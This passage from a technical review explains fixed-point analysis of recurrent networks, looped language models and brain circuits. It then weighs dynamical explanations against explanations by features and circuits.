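If x₁ and z start at 1 and the others at 0, activity passes down the chain, and its total hardly changes until the activity nears the end. The recorded neuron is still above 0.99 after ten units of time, then drops to 0.56 at 20 units and 0.04 at 30. If x₁ and z both start at the same other value, such as 0.5, z stays close to that value for the first ten units.

An experimenter who records z for ten time units will see it hold whatever value it starts with. The simplest model that fits is dz/dt = 0, a line attractor. But every eigenvalue of the real system is −1, and its only fixed point is the state with no activity. A longer recording would show that this model is wrong, and so would perturbing z. If a pulse raises z by 1 without affecting the chain, only 5% of the increase remains after three time units, whereas the model predicts that all of it will last.

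Jamkhandi and colleagues acknowledge that partial recordings may lead to mismatches between a model's mechanism and the brain's. More data from the same neurons won't necessarily help, because a model with the wrong mechanism may already fit those neurons' activity almost perfectly.

Researchers can check a fitting method by trying it on artificial systems whose dynamics are known. Versteeg and colleagues (2025) built the Computation-through-Dynamics Benchmark for this purpose, with simulated datasets and measures of model performance. Jamkhandi and colleagues followed its procedure for the memory task on which JEDI recovered a central fixed point and an approximate ring. They simulated 2,880 trials, covering 36 stimulus directions with 20 variations of each in four periods of the task.

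The fitted model reproduced activity with an R² of 0.94, but a model can score highly without recovering the mechanism, as the false line attractor in the chain example would. Jamkhandi and colleagues also compared plots of the two networks' fixed points and found a close resemblance. A stricter comparison would also measure the distances between corresponding fixed points and the differences between their eigenvalues. Even then, success on a simulated network with every unit visible doesn't guarantee success on a brain, where most neurons are unrecorded.

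The light experiments in the motor cortex test claims about dynamics on real neurons. O'Shea and colleagues fitted an ordinary low-dimensional linear system to reaches without stimulation, alongside their network of excitatory and inhibitory units. The two explained similar shares of the variance, much as rival models of the context-dependent decision fitted the monkeys' recordings equally well. But the effect of the light faded fast, while the linear system predicted a slow decay. When the researchers included stimulated trials in the fit, the linear system reproduced the fast decay. It failed again when they shuffled the simulated stimulation among the neurons, so it had learned to cancel one particular pattern of stimulation but not others like it.

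## What has the method shown in networks that process language and images?

The artificial networks described so far learned simplified laboratory tasks with a handful of inputs. Text is a harder test because each input can be any of tens of thousands of words, and nobody knows in advance what a network has to keep track of. In *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) analysed networks that read a review word by word and classify it as positive or negative.

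### Counting good and bad words

"Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics" covers four architectures (plain RNN, UGRNN, GRU and LSTM), each trained on three collections of text: 50,000 film reviews from IMDB, 500,000 reviews from Yelp, and 11,855 sentences from other film reviews. The paper analyses the best-performing network for each combination of architecture and collection. In the LSTM trained on Yelp, two or three principal components accounted for about 90% of the variance in activity. With the word input set to zero, the search found about 500 slow points along a curve. The curve was aligned with the output weights, so the state's position on it gave the network's current estimate of whether the review was positive or negative.

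Activity along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ is multiplied by λ at every word, so its time constant is about 1/|ln|λ|| words. The slowest direction had a time constant of about 1,000 words, and the next two had time constants of about 100. Over the average Yelp review, which has about 175 words, a signal keeps 84% of its strength along the slowest direction and 17% along the next two. Few directions can therefore carry information from the start of a review to its end.

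Near a slow point, a displacement δh obeys

δhₜ = J_rec δhₜ₋₁ + J_inp xₜ

where x encodes the word, and J_rec and J_inp are the Jacobians with respect to the state and the input. Along the slowest direction, a word read k steps before the end changes the final state by

λᵏ r (ℓ · J_inp x)

Here r is the direction of the line attractor, and ℓ is the selection vector. The dot product had one sign for words like "amazing", the opposite sign for words like "horrible", and was near zero for neutral words. Since λ is almost 1, a word's position in the review hardly matters, and the network roughly counts positive and negative words.

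The linear approximation predicts single steps fairly well. When Maheswaranathan and colleagues updated the state with the linear system at the nearest slow point, the error was about 10% of the state's length. These errors accumulated over a whole review, and the linearized LSTM classified reviews much worse than the original. A linear model trained directly on the task was only about 3% less accurate than the LSTM, so the failure comes from approximation errors rather than a need for more complex dynamics.

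All four architectures used approximate line attractors, although the plain RNN trained on Yelp also had an unstable oscillation. The agreement is less surprising because much of the task can be done by adding up one weight per word. A bag-of-words classifier, which does this and ignores word order, scored 93.37% on Yelp, compared with 95.84% for the best network, and it beat all four networks on IMDB.

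### How "not" changes the next word

Counting positive and negative words can't explain how a network processes a phrase like "not bad". In *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis*, Maheswaranathan and Sussillo (2020) shuffled the words in Yelp reviews and found that a GRU's accuracy fell by about 4%, to near the level of a bag-of-words model. The network was therefore using word order in a way that the line attractor didn't explain.

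A model with two variables shows why the linear account misses this. Let x be the position on the line attractor and n a displacement away from it. The word "not" sets n to 1, and n then halves with each further word. A word of valence v moves x by

(1 − 2n) v

If "bad" has a valence of −1, it normally moves x by −1, but straight after "not" it moves x by +1. With one neutral word in between, n is 0.5 and "bad" has no effect. With two, "bad" moves x by −0.5. The product nv causes this change in meaning. The linear approximation drops that product because n and v are both zero at the point on the line where the analyst linearizes, which makes the product's first derivatives zero there.

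Maheswaranathan and Sussillo therefore calculated J_inp at the state the network reached after reading each of the 10,000 most common words, and compared it with J_inp on the line. The words that changed J_inp most included "not", "never", "very" and "definitely", along with less obvious ones such as "poisoning". These words push the state off the line into a region where later words have different effects. Two dimensions contained 96.2% of the variance in these pushes, and activity in them decayed with average time constants of 2.6 and 4.3 words.

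To test whether the network needs these dimensions, the researchers removed them from its state at every step. The network stopped responding to modifiers but still added up ordinary words. Its initial state also lay off the line, in a direction that strengthens the effect of a review's first words. Removing that displacement lowered test accuracy by 0.17%, while removing a random pair of dimensions had no effect.

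Maheswaranathan and Sussillo then added what they had learned to the bag-of-words model. They let modifier words, and the beginning and end of a review, change the weights of nearby words by an amount that faded with distance. On Yelp, this raised the model's accuracy from 93.57% to 95.63%, closing about 90% of the gap to the GRU. This is a practical test of the explanation, but similar accuracy doesn't by itself prove a similar mechanism, and on IMDB the extended model beat the GRU it was meant to imitate. The experiment that removed dimensions from the network's state is more direct evidence of the mechanism.

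### More than two classes

A network that sorts articles into N topics has to store only N − 1 numbers, because only the differences between the topics' running totals matter. Totals of 5, 3 and 1, for example, favour the same topic by the same margins as totals of 7, 5 and 3. In *The geometry of integration in text classification RNNs*, Aitken, Ramasesh and colleagues (2020) found this pattern in trained networks. With three topics, the slow points filled an approximate triangle with one corner for each topic, and with four they filled a tetrahedron.

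The slow points formed different shapes for other kinds of label. For star ratings, which have an order, they lay on a two-dimensional sheet even when there were five possible ratings. When a text could have several labels at once, such as several emotions, the slow points formed something like a square or cube, which makes sense because the network has to keep a separate total for each label.

Aitken and colleagues could predict the number of dimensions without examining the network. They counted how often each word occurred in each class and found how many dimensions were needed to describe most of the variation in those counts. The prediction doesn't always hold, because a strong penalty on large weights during training can reduce the number of dimensions and a weak one can increase it.

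*Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* reports an exception to the pattern. It uses SNIPS, a collection of seven types of voice-assistant request, such as asking for a weather forecast or some music. Seven classes should require six dimensions, but four captured 95% of the variance in a GRU and a plain RNN, and five did in an LSTM. A search started from more than 25,000 states found only three attractors in a GRU with 16 units, so the network can't have had one per request type. Its states at the end of each sentence still formed seven compact clusters, each closely aligned with the output weights for its class.

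Fewer dimensions can suffice because even a plane has room for seven classes. Seven points spaced around a circle can each lie furthest out in their own direction. The network can also do without the missing attractors, because requests are short and the state only has to be in the right cluster at the last word. The attractors show where the state would drift if the network kept running without input, which the task never requires. For this task, the paths that sentences take through state space explain more than the attractors do.

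The same study examined ATIS, a collection of airline enquiries, nearly three quarters of which are about flights. A GRU classified 93.7% of the test enquiries correctly. Its F1 score was 0.97 for flights but 0 for meals, which had six training examples. The network's states for most of the rare classes merged into one dense region. This locates the failure inside the network, although we would have expected the failure anyway from the shortage of examples.

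### A moving fixed point in an image classifier

The Continuous Thought Machine, a recurrent network that classifies an image in 50 internal steps, processes the image once and then repeatedly attends to different parts of the result. It reads its answer from a memory of which pairs of units have been active together. This memory changes at every step, so freezing it at different steps gives different fixed points, which trace a curve through state space.

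The state follows this curve about one step late. Over 128 images, Hannagan measured the state's mean distance as 5.9 from the previous step's fixed point, 41.4 from the current one and 40.7 from the one two steps earlier.

The lag results mostly from strong attraction. One step typically multiplied the distance to a fixed point by 0.11, so a state 41.4 away would end up about 4.6 away. By then, the fixed point had usually moved by about 37. Any network with such strong attraction and such fast-moving fixed points would lag in much the same way.

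Networks with random recurrent weights also had only attracting fixed points, so this property can't explain how the trained network recognises objects. Training could still have determined where the fixed points lie and how they move.

The positions of the fixed points contain information about the image. A linear decoder trained on the first step's fixed points identified which of 50 classes an image belonged to 82% of the time, compared with 75% for a decoder given the average image features. But most of the curve was the same for every image. This shared curve accounted for 66% of the variance in the fixed points, and differences between classes accounted for about 10%, mostly as sideways shifts from the curve.

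Hannagan also tested what the network uses by freezing its state after the fourth step while the memory kept accumulating. Accuracy fell from 73% to 28%, even though the network became more confident. The network's answer therefore depends on the many states along the path, and freezing the memory to find a fixed point leaves out part of the mechanism that produces the answer. These results come from one trained network and a sample of ImageNet pictures.

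Pacifico, Fanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Approximating velocity fields with planted point attractors via Neural-ODEs for classification purposes*, took the opposite approach and built a network with known fixed points. It obeys

dx/dt = −x + A₁ f(A₂x + b₂) + b₁

The image sets the starting state, which should then flow to a fixed point that represents the image's class. Requiring the velocity to be zero at the chosen points gives linear equations for A₁. These equations leave part of A₁ free, so training can change the flow without moving the fixed points.

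The construction guarantees that the fixed points exist but not that they attract nearby states. Training made them attracting even when every direction had initially been unstable, so training produced the stability in this network, unlike in the Continuous Thought Machine. Pacifico and colleagues acknowledge that the network is no more accurate than an ordinary feedforward network of the same size and needs more computation. Its advantage is that the fixed points have known meanings from the start.

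### What counts as time in a transformer?

Nearly all large language models are transformers, which divide text into tokens (words or parts of words) and usually pass them once through a stack of layers. Fixed-point analysis needs a rule that acts again and again on a state of constant size. A transformer has several sequences of steps that could serve as time:

| Steps | Is the rule the same at each step? | Does the state keep its size? |
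|---|---|---|
| Layers of an ordinary transformer | No, each layer has its own weights | Yes, for a given text |
| Repeated passes through the same layers | Yes | Yes, for a given text |
| Generated tokens | Yes | No, the stored context grows |

If we treat layers as time steps, the flow field changes at every step. The next layer may change a state that the previous one left unchanged, so a fixed point of one layer need not be a fixed point of the model. The model also has a set number of layers, so it is unclear what it means for a state to settle eventually.

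Eigenvalues also become unreliable. Suppose one layer's Jacobian has rows (0.1, 3) and (0, 0.1), and the next layer's has rows (0.1, 0) and (3, 0.1). All the eigenvalues are 0.1, so repeating either layer would eventually shrink any displacement. But the first layer turns the displacement (0, 1) into (3, 0.1), and the second turns that into (0.3, 9.01), which is about nine times as long as the original.

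If each generated token counts as a time step, the model applies the same rule at every step, but it also stores information about every earlier token and uses it later. A model that repeats one sentence forever produces a cycle in its text while its stored context keeps growing. The model also usually samples each token at random, and a jump from one token to another has no derivative, so it can't be used to build a Jacobian.

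Theorists can remove some of these difficulties by simplifying the model. *First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics* (2026) treats depth as continuous time in Mamba, a state-space model that reads text with a recurrent state instead of a transformer's attention. If the parameters stay the same at every depth, the first token can approach only a discrete set of limit points, mainly unit vectors along the coordinate axes. Layers in real models normally have different parameters, so we can't infer from this result where a trained model's activity goes.

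### Fixed points in looped language models

Looped language models, also called recurrent-depth transformers, fit the method much better because they send the text through the same layers repeatedly before predicting the next token. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) studied four of them on 256 problems from GSM8K, a set of school-level mathematics questions, and used the state after 128 loops as an approximate fixed point. Huginn, Parcae and a version of Llama converted to use loops approached their fixed points quickly, but Ouro kept drifting.

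Each loop contains several layers, and each layer had its own fixed point. For example, if the first layer changes x to 0.5x + 1 and the second changes it to 0.5x − 1, the state settles at −2/3 before the first layer and 2/3 after it. The state still moves within each loop, but it follows the same path every time. In the real models, the attention pattern in each layer settled as the states did.

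In this example, x ends up at the same values wherever it starts, so a model that received its text only at the start would lose that information. The three models that converged avoid this by adding the text's representation at every loop, which Ouro doesn't do. If a loop changes x to 0.25x + e, where e represents the text, x settles at 4e/3, which still depends on the text. Blayney and colleagues found that in networks with random weights, adding the text at every loop made most designs converge and no design converged without it, so architecture explains part of the stability here too.

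Blayney and colleagues also tested whether stability affects performance. They trained versions of a 140-million-parameter model in which a number, ρ, set how much of the state carried over linearly to the next loop. Training used at most 16 loops. With ρ at 0.25, predictions stayed about as good far beyond 16 loops, whereas with ρ at 1 the state kept growing and the predictions got worse. Because the models differed in little else, this is good evidence that stability lets a model keep predicting well for more loops than it ran in training. The researchers say it is still unclear whether settling helps or limits reasoning.

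Stable fixed points can also reduce the memory a looped transformer needs. A transformer stores intermediate results, called keys and values, for every earlier token, and a looped one normally stores them for every loop. If the states have settled, the last loop's results should be enough. *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* (Huang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested this on models with up to 1.6 billion parameters. In a model trained with the same number of loops throughout, keeping only the last loop's results reduced accuracy on GSM8K from 50.6% to 21.2%. Models whose number of loops varied during training stayed within 0.4 points of their usual average across a set of tests while storing a third as much.

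The training method can create fixed points even when the number of loops stays the same during training. Huang and colleagues trained models with five loops and then ran them for 64. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts text, rose by more than 25% when training had adjusted the weights using all five loops, but by at most 2% when it had used only the last two.

Tokens in the same text can settle after different numbers of loops. In Huginn, some later tokens settled before earlier ones, and a token's position was only weakly correlated with the number of loops it needed (0.14). Huang and colleagues counted a token as settled once its state changed by less than 2% per loop. This threshold is looser than those used for small RNNs, and states that are still drifting could meet it. The memory test is more informative because it checks whether the remaining movement affects the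 output.

*Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026) examines the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, a recurrent network for solving puzzles. It reports that the network can have several fixed points for a single problem, some of which correspond to incorrect solutions. The network usually stays at the first fixed point it reaches, which is often the one closest to where it started. This comes closer to explaining particular errors than measuring stability does, but the evidence is from qualitative experiments.

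Researchers have also studied the internal workings of recurrent agents that play Sokoban, a game about pushing boxes to target squares. The agents update their state three times per move. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that such agents play better with extra computation, which raises the question of whether they plan. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) finds the plan in particular channels of the state, whose activity represents the directions in which the player or a box is likely to move. This explanation relies on what parts of the state represent, not on fixed points. An analyst could search for fixed points by holding the board image constant, but three updates may be too few for the agent to get near one.

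Among large language models, researchers have so far applied the method only to looped transformers with at most a few billion parameters. These studies show that fixed points exist and explain what makes them stable and how engineers can use them. They don't trace a particular ability, such as following an instruction, to an arrangement of fixed points, the way Maheswaranathan and Sussillo traced the effect of "not" to two dimensions beside a line attractor. The standard method doesn't apply to ordinary transformers, which include most of the language models in use, because they don't repeatedly apply one rule to a state of constant size.

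## Do dynamical explanations compete with explanations by features and circuits?

The explanation of how a network processes "not bad" already combined the two kinds of description. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo described a line attractor, which belongs to the dynamics. They then removed two directions beside it to see what the network could no longer do, which is how interpretability researchers test a feature. Neuroscientists and philosophers, however, have argued for years about which kind of description provides the explanation.

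### Connections between neurons or movement through a space

The 2023 CCN conference workshop *Reconciling the dichotomy between Sherringtonian and Hopfieldian views on neural computations* takes its labels for the two sides from Charles Sherrington, who traced reflexes to connections between neurons, and John Hopfield, who showed how a network can store memories as attractors. Sherringtonians explain a mental ability by following signals from neuron to neuron. To explain how an animal judges which way dots are moving, they would say that some neurons in a visual area respond to rightward motion and others to leftward motion, neurons in a second area add up the difference, and the animal chooses when the total reaches a threshold. Hopfieldians explain the same judgement by the movement of the population state along a choice axis.

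Both sides accept that neurons and populations matter, but they disagree about which comes first in an explanation. By analogy, a window breaks because a ball hits it and the glass is brittle, and the glass's molecular structure then explains why it is brittle. Hopfieldians likewise bring in the connections between neurons at the second step, to explain how populations behave, whereas Sherringtonians start with the connections.

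One Hopfieldian argument is that the identity of the neurons can't matter much, because experimenters find the same trajectories whichever neurons they sample. This is reasonable for recordings but not for interventions. For example, the two-unit networks with n = (2, 2) and n = (3, 1) follow the same path whenever their units are equally active, but exciting only the first unit has 1.5 times as much effect in the n = (3, 1) network as in the other.

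Another argument is that circuits would need too many neurons. People wave both to greet someone and to call for help, and if each meaning needed its own pathway to the arm, the number of pathways would grow rapidly. This argument applies to circuits in which every neuron has one fixed meaning, but not to circuits whose nodes are patterns across a population, like the eight-node circuit that Langdon and Engel fitted.

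Hopfieldians also object that connections can't be rearranged fast enough to switch between computations. The context-dependent network switches without rearranging its connections, because the context input changes the slopes of the units' response curves.

The most general argument for dynamical explanations is that they cover more systems. We can describe any circuit as a system that moves through a state space, but some systems may have no useful description in terms of nodes and connections. This is true, but pendulums and thermostats also move through state spaces, so a state-space description doesn't explain a particular system until someone specifies the flow field.

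Hopfieldians have a stronger case where a property of the population predicts behaviour. Rigotti and colleagues (2013) analysed prefrontal recordings from monkeys that had to remember two pictures in order. The activity varied in fewer dimensions on error trials than on correct ones, and the difference disappeared when the analysis left out nonlinear mixed selectivity. A single neuron has no such dimensionality, so this explanation of the errors has to refer to the population. The finding is still a correlation, and it doesn't explain why the dimensionality fell. The workshop's organisers list similar gaps in the Hopfieldian view, including the roles of different cell types and the circuits that produce the state spaces.

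### Must a model's variables stand for parts?

Philosophers have had a parallel dispute about mechanisms. Kaplan and Craver (2011), in *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience*, argue that a dynamical model explains a phenomenon only if its elements plausibly map onto elements of the mechanism behind it. As Ross (2015) describes the requirement in *Dynamical Models and Explanation in Neuroscience*, the model's variables must correspond to the mechanism's parts, activities or organisation, and the dependencies between variables must correspond to causal relations between parts. On this view, other models can describe or predict a phenomenon but don't explain it.

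Kaplan and Craver discuss the Haken–Kelso–Bunz model of two-handed movement. People who wag both index fingers can alternate them at low speed, but at high speed they slip into moving them in mirror symmetry. The model describes the phase difference φ between the fingers:

dφ/dt = −a sin φ − 2b sin 2φ

Alternation is the fixed point at φ = π. The slope of the right-hand side there is a − 4b, so alternation is stable only if b/a is above 1/4. Mirror symmetry, at φ = 0, has slope −a − 4b and is always stable. If b/a falls below 1/4 as the fingers speed up, alternation becomes unstable and the fingers switch to mirror symmetry. The fixed-point analysis succeeds, but by Kaplan and Craver's standard the model describes the switch without explaining it, because φ, a and b are not parts of a brain or a hand.

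Silberstein and Chemero proposed a more generous standard in 2008. As Ross reports it, a model explains a phenomenon if it describes it accurately and predicts what would have happened in different circumstances. How demanding this standard is depends on which circumstances count. In the chain of 20 hidden neurons from an earlier section, the false line attractor correctly predicted the recorded neuron for ten units of time from any of the starting values, but failed when a pulse raised that neuron alone. If the circumstances include pushes to the system's inner parts, a model will rarely meet the standard without getting something right about the mechanism.

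Ross's own objection to Kaplan and Craver is that some explanations work by leaving the parts out. Many neurons, including some in crustaceans and in the rat cortex, begin to fire at a very low rate once the current into them is strong enough, and fire steadily faster as it increases. They do this with very different ion channels, the pores that let charged particles through the cell membrane. In 1986, Ermentrout and Kopell proved that a whole family of models of such neurons reduces to one equation:

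dθ/dt = (1 − cos θ) + (1 + cos θ) r

Here θ is a position on a circle, each full turn is one spike, and r is the input. If r is negative, there are two fixed points, a resting state and a threshold. They merge at r = 0 and disappear when r is positive, so the neuron fires repeatedly. Substituting x = tan(θ/2) gives dx/dt = r + x², the equation Koch and Nandan used for a ghost. A full turn therefore takes π/√r, and the firing rate is √r/π, which rises continuously from zero as r increases.

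A list of a neuron's channels can explain why that neuron fires as it does, but not why neurons with different channels fire the same way. Adding more detail only makes the neurons look more different. The reduction explains their shared behavior by showing which details don't affect it. Explaining why a particular neuron behaves this way still requires knowing its channels.

Trained networks raise the same kind of question, because plain and gated networks store three bits with similar layouts of fixed points despite their different equations. Maheswaranathan and colleagues observed this similarity in a sample of networks, whereas Ermentrout and Kopell proved the similarity they reported. The similarity between trained networks therefore still needs an explanation of the kind Ross describes.

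Mechanisms can need dynamics just as much. Bechtel and Abrahamsen made the case for "dynamic mechanistic explanation" in 2010, with models of the daily biological clock as their example. Many such clocks contain a protein that slows its own production after a delay. If x is the departure from the normal level, a very simple version is

dx/dt = −k x(t − τ)

With k = 1, a disturbance dies out when the delay τ is 1 but grows into an oscillation when τ is 2. The change comes when kτ passes π/2. In a real cell, something else would eventually limit the oscillation's growth. A diagram of the parts shows the same loop in both cases, so it doesn't explain on its own why the clock oscillates. Zednik (2011), in *Nature of Dynamical Explanation*, also challenges the usual opposition between dynamical and mechanistic explanation, and accepts that some dynamical models describe mechanisms while others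 don't.

For a trained RNN, Kaplan and Craver's requirement is easy to meet. The flow field is written in terms of units and connections, so a fixed-point analysis starts from a complete description of the parts. The requirement matters more when researchers offer the network as a model of a brain. No unit in Mante and colleagues' network corresponds to a particular neuron in the monkeys, and the line attractor in the mouse hypothalamus depends on neuropeptides, which a network with only fast connections lacks.

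### A compass whose wiring is known

Researchers have described both the dynamics and the connections of the system behind the fly's sense of direction. In *A unifying perspective on neural manifolds and circuits for cognition*, Langdon, Genkin and Engel (2023) use this example to argue that neuroscientists should study circuits and manifolds together. A manifold is the set of states that a population's activity visits, often a curve or surface with far fewer dimensions than there are neurons.

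The direction an animal faces is an angle, and in both flies and mice the population states for all headings form a ring. In the fly, the neurons themselves lie in a circle. A few neighbouring neurons are active at any time, and this bump of activity travels around the circle as the fly turns. When experimenters used light to create a second bump, the first one disappeared.

Theorists had proposed a circuit for this more than 20 years before anyone could check it. Heading neurons excite their neighbours and inhibit the whole circle, so one bump survives and persists. Two further groups of neurons copy the bump and send it back to the heading neurons slightly displaced, one group clockwise and the other anticlockwise. Let θ be a neuron's preferred heading and α the current heading, and let the bump have the shape cos(θ − α). If the displacement is s and the two groups have strengths p and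 q, the returning input is

p cos(θ − α − s) + q cos(θ − α + s)

which equals

(p + q) cos s cos(θ − α) + (p − q) sin s sin(θ − α)

The first term has the shape of the bump and holds it in place. The second is positive on one side of the bump and negative on the other, so it pushes the bump around the ring. While the fly holds still, p equals q and the bump stays in place. When the fly turns, one group becomes more active than the other, and the bump moves at a speed that increases with p − q.

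Researchers later reconstructed the fly's wiring with electron microscopes and found neurons with these connections, including the displaced return paths. In this report's terms, heading is a feature, the heading and rotation neurons form a circuit, and the ring is an approximate continuous attractor. These descriptions are compatible, but they contain different information. For example, in the simplified equation, silencing the group with strength q should make the bump drift even when the fly holds still, which we couldn't have predicted from the ring.

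The ring of activity in mice reveals little about the wiring that produces it. Mouse heading cells are scattered across several brain regions, and researchers have not found strong excitation between them in rodents. Models can produce almost the same ring without that excitation, using inhibition between heading cells and rotation cells. Langdon and colleagues conclude that a manifold without a causal mechanism is only a description. This is fair for the shape of the activity, but a flow field also predicts what will happen after the state is perturbed.

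A known dynamical mechanism can also guide the search for a circuit. Researchers trained RNNs to track their position in a simulated space, and some units came to resemble the brain's grid cells, which fire at regularly spaced locations. The connections of any single unit looked random, but when the researchers sorted the units by what they responded to and averaged over many of them, they saw nearby units exciting each other against a background of inhibition, as in the older hand-built models. Langdon and colleagues doubt that anyone would have found this pattern without those models.

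### Translating between the vocabularies

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, define a feature as any subspace of a network's representation space, and leave it to further evidence whether the feature means anything. The direction of a line attractor fits this definition well. The closest translations are:

| In the dynamical description | In the language of features and circuits |
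|---|---|
| Position along a line attractor | The value of a feature |
| Direction of the line, ρ | The direction in which the feature appears |
| Selection vector, s | The direction through which the network reads inputs into the feature |
| Rank-one connections, m nᵀ/N | A connection that reads along n and writes along m |
| Basin boundary, saddle, speed | No ready counterpart |

A recurrent feature thus has two directions, and confusing them leads to wrong predictions. In the two-dimensional model of the motion context, dx/dt = y and dy/dt = −y. The line of fixed points lies along (1, 0), and the selection vector is (1, 1). Pushes of (0.5, 0.5), (0.5, −0.5) and (0, 1) produce lasting changes of 1, 0 and 1 along the line. An analyst who knew only the line's direction would expect the first two pushes to have the same effect and the third to have none.

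The analyst can repair this without mentioning attractors by treating y as a second feature with a connection to x. This circuit predicts all three results if its connections have the right strengths and the analyst follows the activity over time. It also predicts that if y were removed by holding it at zero, a motion pulse and a colour pulse would each leave 0.5, so the network could still remember but no longer select.

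A basin boundary is harder to express as a feature. In the one-bit memory, the outcome of setting x₁ to 0.2 depends on x₂. If x₂ is 0, the state moves to the memory for +1, but if x₂ is −1/2, it falls back to −1, even though the feature x₁ has the same value in both cases. Features also don't mark the saddle, where such outcomes divide. They don't capture speed either, because an input that slows the whole flow field leaves the feature values and their order unchanged. A circuit with all its weights contains this information, but we have to compute the flow to extract it.

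A list of fixed points is also incomplete, because it leaves out which units and weights produce the points and what the points represent. If we reverse the sign of the output weight in the one-bit memory, the attractor that stood for "left" now stands for "right", although every fixed point and eigenvalue stays the same. Similarly, a line attractor can accumulate evidence about the direction of moving dots or the sentiment of a review. To tell which, we have to examine what moves the state along the line and how the network uses the state's position.

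Dynamical researchers disagree about whether states need meanings. Some philosophers turned to dynamics partly to avoid talk of representations. Hopfieldians make representation central, but they count a state as a representation only if it can occur without its usual cause, can be right or wrong about something, and helps produce behaviour. A memory attractor meets the first condition because it outlasts its input. Whether it meets the other two depends on facts about the task and the output that the fixed point doesn't contain.

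### Where interpretability researchers place dynamics

Interpretability researchers mostly regard dynamics as one more kind of structure to look for. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) list trajectories through state space alongside neurons, features, circuits and the geometry of population activity. They describe these approaches as compatible and suggest using trajectories for computations that are recurrent or extend over time. They advise treating the choice among approaches as a hypothesis. A researcher who finds a structure in the population should check whether a few neurons are enough to explain the behaviour, and one who finds a selective neuron should check whether the population can do without it.

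In their survey, Barez and colleagues link early work on the dynamics of recurrent networks to the recent discovery of circuits in language models. In 1991, Jeffrey Elman used principal component analysis to follow the hidden states of a recurrent network as it read sentences word by word. Soon afterwards, other researchers extracted finite automata from recurrent networks.

A finite automaton has a finite number of states and a rule for moving between them with each input. The three-bit memory is close to one, with its eight attractors as the states and its pulses as the inputs. But the automaton leaves out how strong or how long a pulse must be to flip a bit. An automaton describes a line attractor even less well, because a line attractor holds a continuous range of values, which an automaton can only approximate with many separate states. Fixed-point analysis can therefore explain when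 an automaton is a good summary of a network.

Pacifico and colleagues come closest to treating dynamics as a sufficient explanation. They use the term "dynamical interpretability" for understanding a network through its fixed points, their stability, the basins around them and the trajectories between them, without reconstructing what each neuron or weight contributes. This works unusually well in their classifier because they assigned a class to each fixed point before training. In an ordinary trained network, an analyst would have to work out those labels, usually by using features.

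### Different levels or different predictions

Two explanations can differ because they describe one mechanism at different levels. For example, the rank-one network whose overlap between m and n is 2 stores a bit because it has two attractors, and it has two attractors because the overlap exceeds 1. From either explanation, we would expect the network to lose the bit if we reduced the overlap to 0.5. The explanation by overlap also accounts for why the attractors vanish, while the one by attractors shows how the overlap contributes to memory.

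Hu and colleagues describe a case in the mouse premotor cortex where neither level of explanation is enough. Li and colleagues (2016) briefly silenced this area while mice were preparing a movement. Silencing one hemisphere displaced the activity, but it soon recovered. After they silenced both, the activity had not recovered by the end of the delay before the movement. An attractor fits both results, since a state returns after a small push and may not return after a large one. But only the connections between the hemispheres explain why silencing one of them counts as a small push, since each side can hold the plan and restore it in the other.

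Dynamical explanations and explanations by features and circuits are most clearly complementary in artificial networks, where every valid description has to follow from the same equations. The Jacobian's entries are connection strengths multiplied by slopes of the activation function, and its eigenvectors are directions in activation space that can serve as features. If a circuit and a flow field for the same network, each meant to be complete, predicted different effects of the same intervention, at least one of them would be wrong.

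Researchers rarely have complete descriptions, though, and incomplete ones can make conflicting predictions. Suppose a network stores a number a by rotating its state, from (a, 0) at the start to (0, a) after a quarter turn. A decoder trained at the start identifies (1, 0) as the direction of the memory feature. If the memory stays in that direction, removing the state's component along it a quarter turn later should destroy the number. The dynamical account predicts no effect, because that component is zero by then. The result would therefore rule out one of the two accounts. A feature account in which the direction rotates at the right speed would also predict no effect, but it would include the dynamics as its rule for the rotation.

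Many of the sharpest disputes are not between dynamics and circuits. For example, selection-vector modulation and input modulation are competing dynamical accounts of the same decision. Joshi and colleagues would say that the monkey recordings identify only an equivalence class, a set of explanations that can't be distinguished using the available evidence. They also warn against using one kind of evidence to support another kind of claim. Decoding a variable from a network doesn't show that changing the variable would change the behaviour, and a successful intervention doesn't show that there is only one mechanism.

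Interventions can mislead whether we explain a network by its dynamics or by its features and circuits. Hu and colleagues mention that suddenly silencing one brain area in zebra finches disrupts their song at once, but birds with permanent damage to that area recover. The sudden silencing also disturbs areas downstream, so its effect doesn't reveal what the silenced area itself does. Pushing a state off an attractor or deleting a feature raises the same problem if the rest of the network depends on that activity.

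The other serious argument for competition is that one kind of explanation may generalize to new networks better than the other. Hu and colleagues cite cases where a circuit's algorithm stayed much the same through training and across model sizes while different components carried it out. They also cite cases where individual features changed between training runs but the subspaces they occupied did not. In the three-bit memory task, the layout of fixed points was similar across architectures that arranged their activity differently, which favours a dynamical explanation there. But in the interval task that Turner and colleagues studied, networks with the same architecture learned different dynamics, so an explanation based on one network's trajectories would be wrong about another.
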